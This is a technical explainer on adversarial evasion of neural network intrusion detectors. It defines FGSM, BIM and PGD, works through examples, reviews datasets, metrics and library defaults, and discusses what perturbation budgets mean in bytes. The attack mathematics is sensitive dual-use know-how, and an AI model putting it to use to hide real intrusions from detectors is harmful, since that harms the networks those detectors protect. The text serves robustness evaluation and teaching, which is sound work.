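# Fast gradient sign method, basic iterative method and projected gradient descent as attacks on neural intrusion detectors

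## How neural intrusion detectors read network traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Signature-based systems compare traffic with stored patterns of known attacks. Anomaly-based systems model normal traffic and flag departures from it. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that signature-based systems give few false alarms but miss new attacks, while anomaly-based systems can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. Many research systems now classify traffic with a neural network trained on labelled benign and malicious examples.

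Someone who knows a neural network's gradient (how its error changes as each input number changes) can compute a small change to the input that makes the network err. Researchers first studied this weakness closely in image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are three ways to compute such a change. All three operate on a list of numbers, so their effect on an intrusion detector depends on how traffic is converted into numbers and which of those numbers an attacker can change.

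### From packets to a label

Packets from many conversations arrive interleaved at a monitoring point. A program called a flow exporter sorts them into flows by their five-tuple: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, notes that some exporters write one entry per direction and others combine both directions in one entry. For each entry, the exporter computes summary features such as duration, packet counts, byte counts and flags, producing a row called a flow record.

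A row from the NSL-KDD dataset, reprinted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, begins 0, tcp, http, SF, 281, 1951. According to the feature list in the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, these values describe a web connection that lasted less than a second and ended normally, with 281 bytes sent to the server and 1,951 sent back. A later value, 30, is the number of connections to the same host in the past two seconds. The row is labeled "normal". The row printed beneath it shows no bytes in either direction, 138 recent connections to the same host, and an error rate of 100% on those connections. It is labeled "neptune", a denial-of-service attack.

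A neural network needs numerical input, so text values such as "http" must be encoded as numbers. One-hot encoding gives every possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the parent dataset lists 3 protocols and 71 services, so those two features become 74 columns and a 41-feature record grows to 113 inputs, even with the connection-status flag not yet encoded. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) instead codes protocols as integers. This keeps the protocol in one column but gives the protocols a meaningless order and meaningless distances from one another.

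Scaling comes next, because a byte count in the thousands would otherwise swamp an error rate between 0 and 1. The z-score subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, $x' = (x-\mu)/\sigma$. Min-max scaling computes $x' = (x-x_{\min})/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$, which maps any value within the training data's range to between 0 and 1. Z-scores have no fixed bounds. After elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) standardised their traffic features in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, the outliers still required a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. Careful experimenters compute the scaling statistics from the training data alone, as Zaro (2026) did in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* after applying a logarithm to reduce the largest values. The choice of scaling also determines how many bytes or seconds a "small" perturbation represents.

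The network turns the scaled row into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on benign validation traffic to target one false alarm per hundred benign flows.

### Three kinds of network

A feed-forward network passes the whole row through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. elShehaby and Matrawy trained five such detectors, each with 78 inputs, one to five hidden layers and a single output.

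A convolutional network slides small filters along its input to combine neighbouring values. This suits images, where adjacent pixels are related. The column order in a flow record is largely the exporter's convention, so adjacent columns may be unrelated, but the design is still common. Zaro's version has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 128 units.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control what the state keeps and drops. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) built a detector from three LSTM layers of 512 units. They still group packets by five-tuple, but instead of a flow record, the network receives each packet in turn as fifteen numbers: both ports, the protocol, the packet's length, the time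 since the previous packet, its direction, and the TCP flags. It gives an output at every packet.

A detector that works on complete flow records has to wait until the flow ends, whereas Hartl and colleagues' detector can raise an alarm while the attack is still under way. Their approach also doesn't require the designer to choose summary statistics. The main advantage of flow records is that they cope with higher traffic volumes. Neither design here needs to read encrypted payloads. The architecture alone doesn't show which kind of input a study used. Raj and colleagues also trained an LSTM, but on flow records, so it had no packet order to learn from.

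### The datasets and their faults

Four collections of traffic recur in the experiments, and all of them have known defects.

NSL-KDD, the oldest of the datasets, is based on traffic from 1998, when MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated a US Air Force network for nine weeks and launched attacks on it. The organisers of the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used a version with about five million training records of 41 features each. Nine features describe the connection itself, thirteen draw on its contents (failed logins, for example), and nineteen summarise other recent connections. In 2009 Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues reported in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained 21 classifiers, all of which labelled the same 98% of the training records correctly. They made NSL-KDD by removing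 the duplicates and many of the easy records, which left 125,973 records for training and 22,544 for testing. Nobody had validated the original synthetic traffic against a real network, and removing records could not fix that. The University of New Brunswick, where NSL-KDD was made, says it may not represent real networks perfectly. Fraunhofer FKIE advises using it with reservations, if at all.

For UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015, researchers at UNSW Canberra used a commercial traffic generator to produce benign activity and nine types of attack, and captured 100 gigabytes of packets. The capture covers 31 hours and fewer than 45 machines, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *UNSW-NB15* entry. Two of the 49 features usually listed are labels. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* includes a version of the same traffic converted to another feature format, in which 94.6% of the flows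 are benign.

CIC-IDS2017 holds five days of traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which converted the packets into flow records with its own exporter, CICFlowMeter. Many of the dataset's problems come from this conversion. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists duplicated features, miscalculated features, wrongly detected protocols and labelling errors. Other researchers have since released corrected versions, but *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) notes that even the patched exporter lacks the standard timeout that production equipment uses to split long-lived flows. A detector trained on these records therefore learns from durations and counts that a router might never report.

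The corrected data still needs cleaning. Zaro started from a corrected release, dropped addresses, ports and timestamps, and then removed 384,774 of 2,099,971 flows because they duplicated another flow or shared all their features with a flow of a different label. Only 104 web-attack flows remained. Some of the duplicates may be distinct connections that look alike without the identifiers. High scores on this dataset are also suspect. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that a plain decision tree separates the malicious flows perfectly, and suggests that the data or the way people validate on it is flawed. Zaro's results support the second explanation at least partly. A random split puts near-identical flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets. When he instead trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the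 convolutional network's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2%.

CTU-13 differs in that its botnet traffic came from real malware. According to the Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset*, researchers at the Czech Technical University ran botnet samples in thirteen captures in 2011, mixed with normal and background traffic. The laboratory labelled every flow by hand. The infected machines ran Windows XP, so the malware is old. Realistic traffic is also hard to label. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that nobody can certify that background traffic from a live network is benign, and that an infected machine also sends benign packets.

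### What an attacker knows and changes

In this literature, "attack" can mean either the intrusion itself or the manipulation that hides it from the detector. Evasion is an attack in the second sense. The attacker alters the input at test time without changing the trained model, whereas in poisoning the attacker corrupts the training data.

Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, sort studies by how much the attacker knows about the detector. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither and must query the detector for feedback or train a surrogate model and craft attacks on it that may also fool the target. Grey-box settings lie between these. The white-box setting assumes more access than most attackers would have,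 since few defenders publish their models, but it is the right setting for assessing the worst case.

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. For a detector with only two labels, the two are the same, because the only wrong label for malicious traffic is "benign". The distinction matters with twelve labels, as in Raj and colleagues' experiments, because an untargeted attack that changes a port scan's label to "OS scan" counts as a success even though the detector still raises an alarm.

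Researchers can make the change in feature space, the set of numbers the model receives, or in problem space, the actual packets from which an exporter computes those numbers. FGSM, BIM and PGD work in feature space. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that feature-space tests also cover problem-space attacks, because every change to packets ends up as a change to features. They are right that packet changes become feature changes, but many feature vectors don't correspond to any packets, and a detector that fails on impossible records may do better against possible ones. A feature-space result is therefore best read as a pessimistic estimate of robustness, provided the attack was strong.

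### Counting the errors

Hartl and colleagues report 98.3% accuracy per flow on UNSW-NB15, with a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 72.6%. Attacks make up about 3.55% of the flows in their extraction of the dataset. If the test set has the same share, those figures imply roughly the following for every 10,000 flows:

| | Labelled attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| **355 attack flows** | 258 | 97 |
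| **9,645 benign flows** | 70 | 9,575 |

Accuracy is the share of all flows with the right label, (258 + 9,575) / 10,000. Recall, or detection rate, is the share of attack flows that raise an alarm, 258 / 355. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, 258 / 328, and the false-positive rate is 70 / 9,645, or 0.7%. Labelling every flow benign would give 96.5% accuracy here without detecting any attacks.

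Suppose an evasion attack hides half of the 258 detected flows. Recall drops from 73% to 36%, but accuracy drops only from 98.3% to 97.0%. If someone instead perturbs the whole test set, including benign rows, and the only effect is 3,000 new false alarms, accuracy drops to 68.3% even though no additional intrusions get through. Both are failures, but only the first is evasion, and robust accuracy (accuracy measured after the attack) does not distinguish between them. In an extreme case from elShehaby and Matrawy's results, the deepest network had an accuracy of 0.800 but a recall of 0.000 under the largest FGSM perturbation.

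Attack success rate is also ambiguous, and it is almost impossible to interpret unless the denominator is stated. In the first scenario, 129 flows changed from detected to missed, which is 50% of the flows that the detector had caught. Dividing all missed attack flows by all attack flows gives 64%, but that calculation counts 97 flows as successes that the detector had missed anyway.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. With one attack per hundred benign flows, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

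### How traffic differs from images

Traffic records usually have fewer inputs than images. elShehaby and Matrawy's detectors take 78, against 784 for the small greyscale digits in MNIST, a standard image benchmark. Small changes to many inputs add up, and elShehaby and Matrawy cite theoretical work by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues in which vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. Packet sequences can supply more inputs. At fifteen numbers per packet, a flow of sixty packets supplies 900, although many of them are ports and flags that an attacker can't freely alter.

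The inputs are also of mixed types. A flow record combines durations in seconds, byte counts, yes-or-no flags and one-hot columns for categories such as protocol. Pixels are all intensities on the same scale, and a slightly brighter pixel is still valid, but a small change to the one-hot columns for TCP and UDP produces values that match no protocol.

Many features are computed from other features. Bytes per second has to equal bytes divided by duration, and the mean packet length cannot exceed the maximum. Some NSL-KDD features depend on other connections, so the 30 in the web record above can't change unless the traffic around it changes. Other values depend on how the victim's server replies. An attacker decides only what its own host sends and when, so Zaro counts just 42 of his 82 features as under the attacker's control.

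In image research, the perturbation budget stands in for a change that a viewer would not notice. Flow records are not judged by eye, and an extra 200 bytes might be trivial padding in one connection but ruin the intrusion in another. A limit on traffic perturbations therefore has to depend on whether the packets still obey the protocol, whether the intrusion still works, and how much the change burdens the attacker.

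## How the three attacks are defined

FGSM, BIM and PGD all approximate the change to an input that raises the network's loss the most within a fixed limit. The loss, written $J(\theta, x, y)$, is small when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a high probability on input $x$, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on fixed data, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

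The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that number. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute this gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The three original papers mainly use the max norm to limit the change, $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Each feature may change by up to $\varepsilon$, and all of them may change at once. The allowed points form a box centered on the original record, $2\varepsilon$ wide in each dimension.

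### One step: FGSM

Researchers first found adversarial examples for neural networks with a slow optimisation routine. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula. Close to $x$, a straight-line approximation describes the loss:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

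The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every $|\eta_i|$ stays at or below $\varepsilon$. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can choose the changes separately: add $\varepsilon$ where the gradient entry is positive and subtract $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. That gives

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

and a predicted rise in the loss of $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The straight-line approximation is the only inexact step in the derivation.

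Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so an input that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. This doesn't weaken the attack under the max norm, which limits each input separately. A Euclidean limit caps the total distance moved, so the best step becomes $\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$, which puts most of the change in the influential inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes this version under the FGSM name even though it doesn't use the sign, and notes that some people call it the "fast gradient method".

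For example, suppose a detector is a logistic regression on three scaled features, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and bias $-0.5$. Its logit, the score before conversion to a probability, is $z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.5$, and its probability of "attack" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A malicious record $(0.6, 0.3, 0.4)$ has a logit of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65, so the detector raises an alarm.

The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)$ times the weights, or about $(-0.71, 0.35, -0.18)$. Its signs are minus, plus, minus, so FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ changes the record to $(0.4, 0.5, 0.2)$. The logit falls to $-0.1$ and the probability to 0.48, so the detector labels the record benign.

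FGSM is exact for logistic regression. The loss always rises as the logit of a malicious record falls, and the logit is linear in the inputs, so no other point in the box gives a higher loss. The smallest budget that works on this record is therefore the logit divided by the sum of the absolute weights, $0.6/3.5$, or about 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

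The approximation also worked on deep networks, although it isn't guaranteed to. At the same $\varepsilon$, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

### Why the number of inputs matters

In the example above, the logit moved by 0.7, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of inputs, the movement is $\varepsilon m n$. This grows with $n$ even though the limit on each input stays the same, so many invisible changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

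Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. When the weights are similar in size, adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at random typically has an effect of about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so using the gradient makes the effect roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM on GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about one brightness level of an 8-bit image, was enough to change its answer. In its usual form, GoogLeNet reads 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs. An NSL-KDD record has only 41 features, or 122 columns once protocol, service and connection-status flag are one-hot encoded. By the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, using the gradient gives an advantage of a factor of nearly 400 on the photograph but only 6 to 11 on the record.

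Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. Standard initialisation makes their typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\varepsilon m n$ grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, and the 41-feature record needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.42, or 0.25 with 122 columns. If the average weight $m$ were the same in both networks, the 41-feature record would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 26, which is roughly 3,700 times the value for the other network and far too large for scaled features.

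This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because training changes the weights, and pixels and flow features have different scales. The budgets in the original paper do increase as the number of inputs falls, from 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images (3,072 inputs) to 0.25 for MNIST digits (784 inputs), although the experimenters chose those values without searching for the smallest that would work. Attacks on flow records will probably need budgets in the tenths, compared with thousandths for photographs.

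A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes the approximation less reliable, because it has to hold over a longer distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this idea on image networks made of linear pieces. They computed exactly where the network switches from one piece to another along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and in a normally trained MNIST network it typically crossed about a third more than a random line over the same distance.

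Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average, so the pieces it crosses do not all have nearly the same slope. This is strong evidence against near-linearity as the explanation for adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence against FGSM as an attack, since the method only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step than at the beginning. Still, one gradient measured at the original record can be a poor guide to the far side of the box.

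### Many small steps: BIM

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, defined the basic iterative method this way:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

The clipping operation treats each input value separately. It resets a value above $x_i + \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ and a value below $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i - \varepsilon$. These limits stay centred on the original input, so repeated steps can't move the record further and further away. For images, clipping also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

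Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, one brightness level per step, and ran $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which gives 10 steps for $\varepsilon = 8$, 20 for $\varepsilon = 16$ and 36 for $\varepsilon = 32$. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the box with a few steps to spare. They chose the rule heuristically, to let pixels move that far while limiting computation.

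BIM does no better than FGSM on the logistic regression. Four steps of 0.05 take the logit from 0.6 to 0.425, 0.25, 0.075 and $-0.1$, and the record ends at $(0.4, 0.5, 0.2)$, the same point as with FGSM. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so recomputing them adds no information. If BIM has enough steps to reach the edge of the box and is still more effective than FGSM at the same $\varepsilon$, the detector must be nonlinear within the box.

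FGSM and BIM can give different results even on a detector with one input. Suppose the detector's score is $2|x - 0.5| - 0.1$, a positive score means "attack", and a malicious record starts at $x = 0.6$, where the score is 0.1. Both methods move the record left because the score falls in that direction. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ moves it to 0.3, past the benign region between 0.45 and 0.55, and the score rises to 0.3. BIM with a step of 0.1 moves it to 0.5, where the score is $-0.1$, so the record evades detection after one step.

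FGSM would have succeeded here with a budget of 0.1. A larger budget can therefore make FGSM less effective, even though it only adds to the points an attacker may choose from. An attacker can avoid this by trying several budgets and keeping the smallest that works, an option that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes. BIM can overshoot too. If it continues after succeeding, and the software treats the slope at the corner as positive, the next step lands on 0.4 and the score returns to 0.1, so the result depends on whether an implementation returns the last point it visited or the best one.

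Kurakin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and gave them to Inception v3, another image network. FGSM halved the accuracy of the network's first guesses at the smallest budgets, starting from $\varepsilon = 2$. Accuracy then stayed at about that level until $\varepsilon = 32$. Beyond that it fell towards zero, but the noise was also destroying the images for human viewers. BIM did more damage than FGSM up to a budget of about 48 and then stopped improving.

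### Random starts: PGD

Projected gradient descent is a much older and more general method than either attack. It takes a gradient step, and if the result falls outside the permitted set, it moves to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of a single problem that covers both attack and defence:

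$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to a record that makes the network's loss largest. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which chooses parameters so that even the worst allowed change does little harm. FGSM tries to solve the inner problem in one step. The formulation also applies unchanged to network traffic. *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020) uses it with detectors for UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, and FGSM, BIM and PGD are among its methods for the inner problem.

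For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues use the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, the move to the nearest allowed point. The word "descent" is confusing, because the loss goes up. The method descends on the negative of the loss, which comes to the same thing.

Under the max norm, the allowed set is a box and clipping gives the nearest allowed point, so BIM and PGD have the same update. The notation with $\Pi$ is more general because $\mathcal{S}$ can be any set with a known projection method. For a Euclidean limit, projection scales down the whole perturbation until its length is $\varepsilon$. Some later variants use sets that encode rules of network traffic.

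In practice, BIM and PGD differ in their starting point. BIM begins at the original input, whereas Mądry and colleagues begin PGD at a random point in the box and can repeat the whole run from other random points.

To see why this helps, take another one-input detector. Its score is flat at 0.1 up to $x = 0.6$ and then falls with a slope of 0.8. The malicious record is at $x = 0.5$, and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ allows any value from 0.2 to 0.8. The gradient and its sign are both zero at 0.5, so FGSM leaves the record unchanged, as does BIM with any number of steps. A PGD run that happens to start at 0.7 begins with a score of 0.02 and a nonzero gradient. One step of 0.1 then moves the record to 0.8, where the score is $-0.06$ and the detector classifies it as benign.

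Only a third of the allowed interval lies beyond 0.6, so a single random start fails two times in three. Five independent starts all fail about 13% of the time.

A neural network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the box, and a gradient method might stop at a low one. To test whether PGD did this, Mądry and colleagues ran it on five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points for each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but the final losses clustered tightly and had no extreme outliers.

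From this they conjectured that PGD can stand in for every first-order attack, meaning any that uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If such attacks all end at peaks in the loss of about the same height, a network that withstands PGD should withstand the rest. In support, they reported that networks trained against PGD also resisted other attacks. They conceded that much higher isolated peaks might exist where gradient methods seldom find them.

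Restarts still strengthen PGD even though the losses cluster, because inputs with similar losses can fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. An MNIST network trained to resist attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps, and 90.4% under PGD with 20 restarts. One step is also not a safe substitute for many, since networks trained only on FGSM examples with large budgets learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

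It is unclear how far the conjecture applies to intrusion detectors. The 100,000-restart experiment covered ten images, and a flow record has far fewer features than an image, and they are of mixed types. The conjecture also doesn't cover black-box attackers who work without gradients.

### Where a fixed step size fails

PGD is usually run with a constant step size, and its result depends on the size chosen. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that even then it doesn't end up higher. Running more iterations therefore makes an attack look thorough without making it much stronger. The standard method also doesn't adjust when progress stalls.

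Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the box, and checks its progress at set points in the run. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step wasn't halved at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving it goes back to the best point so far. It also adds momentum, so each move partly continues the one before.

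Croce and Hein used the ordinary cross-entropy loss to attack 43 image classifiers trained for robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of them, but the average gain was modest. Mean robust accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. This is a fairly mild correction to the idea that PGD represents all gradient attacks, at least when the step size is well tuned.

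The loss caused much larger failures. In the logistic regression above, the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, so it shrinks as the detector grows more confident that a record is malicious and $p$ approaches 1. Taking the sign restores the full step as long as the gradient isn't exactly zero, but once the logit passes about 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM changes the record, and the detector looks robust because of a rounding error.

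Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, barely below its 81.3% on clean images. A set of four different attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.2%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant, which does not change its decisions, was enough to make ordinary PGD effective again.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, another gradient-based method, and a random search that uses no gradients. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published image models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack remains a common benchmark for image models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it.

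AutoAttack's second loss doesn't transfer directly to intrusion detection because it divides by the gap between the largest logit and those ranked third or lower. A detector that chooses only between "attack" and "benign" has no third logit, so the loss is undefined. A simple alternative is to raise the difference between the two logits directly, which avoids the rounding problem in most cases.

### The definitions side by side

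In the table, $N$ is the number of steps in a run and $R$ the number of runs from different starting points.

| | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | one, of size $\varepsilon$ | $N$, of size $\alpha$ | $N$ per run, of size $\alpha$ |
| **Start** | original input | original input | usually a random allowed point |
| **Projection** | none needed to respect $\varepsilon$ | clip to the box after each step | nearest allowed point after each step |
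| **Gradient calls per record** | 1 | $N$ | $N \times R$ |
| **Free parameters** | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$, $N$ | $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$, $N$, $R$ and the allowed set |

All three may also clip the result to the valid range of the data, and all three depend on the choice of loss.

Attack libraries have default values for the free parameters, and these defaults come from image research. In torchattacks, a library for the PyTorch framework, PGD has a default budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. That budget is about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the earlier estimate for an NSL-KDD record. CleverHans, an older library, has a default budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.05 and 10 steps. Two studies that report using PGD with default settings can therefore differ about tenfold in the change they allow.

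### Misstated definitions

Applied papers sometimes define the attacks wrongly. *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Debicha, Dricot and colleagues, 2021) gives FGSM as $x' = x + \varepsilon\nabla_x J$, without the sign. On the logistic regression above, that formula changes each feature by at most 0.14 when the budget is 0.2. The logit falls only to 0.23, which leaves the probability of attack at 0.56, so the detector still flags the record. The changes also shrink as the detector gets more confident. If $p$ were 0.99, the largest change to any feature would be 0.004.

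Omitting the sign from the formula probably didn't affect their experiments, since they ran the attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose max-norm version includes it. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) had already printed the same unsigned formula under the name "fast gradient sign method" in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

The usual way to restart PGD is to repeat the whole run several times from random starting points and keep the strongest adversarial example for each input, as shown in secml-torch's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*. Debicha and colleagues also write that PGD is "relaunched at each iteration of the attack from many points". Taken literally, this would discard the progress of every step and reduce the attack to a series of single steps from random points.

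Another common mistake is to say that projection is the difference between BIM and PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* does this in its entry on PGD, although its preceding entry on BIM describes the same projection and explains that the library implements BIM as PGD with the max norm and no random start. The BIM entry also wrongly describes the original method as aiming for the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues presented that as a separate method and defined BIM without a target. CleverHans also uses the same code for both attacks, with a switch for the random start. When a study of flow records reports the same accuracy under BIM and PGD, as Debicha and colleagues do, the most likely reason is that the two attacks were almost the same computation.

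Even the original PGD paper, by Mądry and colleagues, misprints the update, evaluating the gradient at the original input $x$ instead of the current point $x_t$. With the formula as printed, every step would go in the same direction, and a run starting from the original input would reproduce FGSM.

A default shared by the Toolbox and CleverHans matters more for intrusion detection than any of these misprints. If the user supplies no labels, both libraries use the model's own prediction as the label to move away from. This makes no difference for malicious flows that the detector catches. But when the detector already misses a flow, the prediction is "benign", so the attack pushes the record towards the "attack" class and may cause the detector to catch it. An evaluation that perturbs every malicious flow in this way can understate the damage.

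## What step count and perturbation budget mean for traffic features

FGSM, BIM and PGD change scaled feature values, so the size of a perturbation in bytes or seconds depends on the scaling formula and the data used to fit it. An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation under z-scoring, and a tenth of the feature's range in the training data under min-max scaling to [0, 1].

### From ε to bytes

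Source bytes, the NSL-KDD feature that counts the data sent to the server, was 281 in the web record described earlier. Consider a training set with as many records as NSL-KDD's, 125,973, in which source bytes run from 0 to 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. (These byte figures are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple.) Replacing one record with a transfer of a billion bytes increases the range 100,000-fold. The standard deviation grows only about 2,800-fold, to 2.8 million bytes, because one value $M$ among $n$ much smaller ones gives $\sigma \approx M/\sqrt{n}$.

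| Value of ε = 0.1 | Z-score | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the outlier** | 100 bytes | 1,000 bytes |
| **With the outlier** | about 280,000 bytes | 100 million bytes |

The other 125,972 records and the attack's code are the same in both rows. With the outlier, an upward step under min-max scaling turns the 281-byte request into a 100-megabyte upload. A downward step under z-scoring gives the request a negative byte count unless the experimenter clips the result at zero. Real traffic also has extreme outliers, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's standardised data.

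The outlier also makes realistic changes smaller after min-max scaling. Adding 200 bytes of padding moves the scaled value by 0.0000002, so a test at ε = 0.1 allows changes up to half a million times larger.

Taking logarithms first, as Zaro did, makes the budget roughly proportional to the feature's value. With $\log(1+x)$ followed by min-max scaling, ε = 0.1 lets a value in this example grow or shrink by a factor of about eight. The 281-byte request can grow to roughly 2,200 bytes or shrink to about 35, and a one-megabyte transfer can grow to about eight megabytes.

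In *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection*, Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026) use a longer preprocessing chain. They take logarithms, rescale by the interquartile range, map each feature's ranks onto a normal distribution, and then whiten the data, which removes correlations between features. They give ε as 0.1 on a "normalized scale", which could refer to more than one stage. If the limit applies to the rank-mapped values, a record at a feature's median can move past about 4% of the training records.

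If the limit applies after whitening, how far each feature can move depends on whether the features move together. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, ε = 0.1 lets both rise by 0.14 standard deviations, but only lets them move 0.03 each in opposite directions. This is arguably a better budget for traffic than a separate limit on each feature, since bytes and packets normally rise together.

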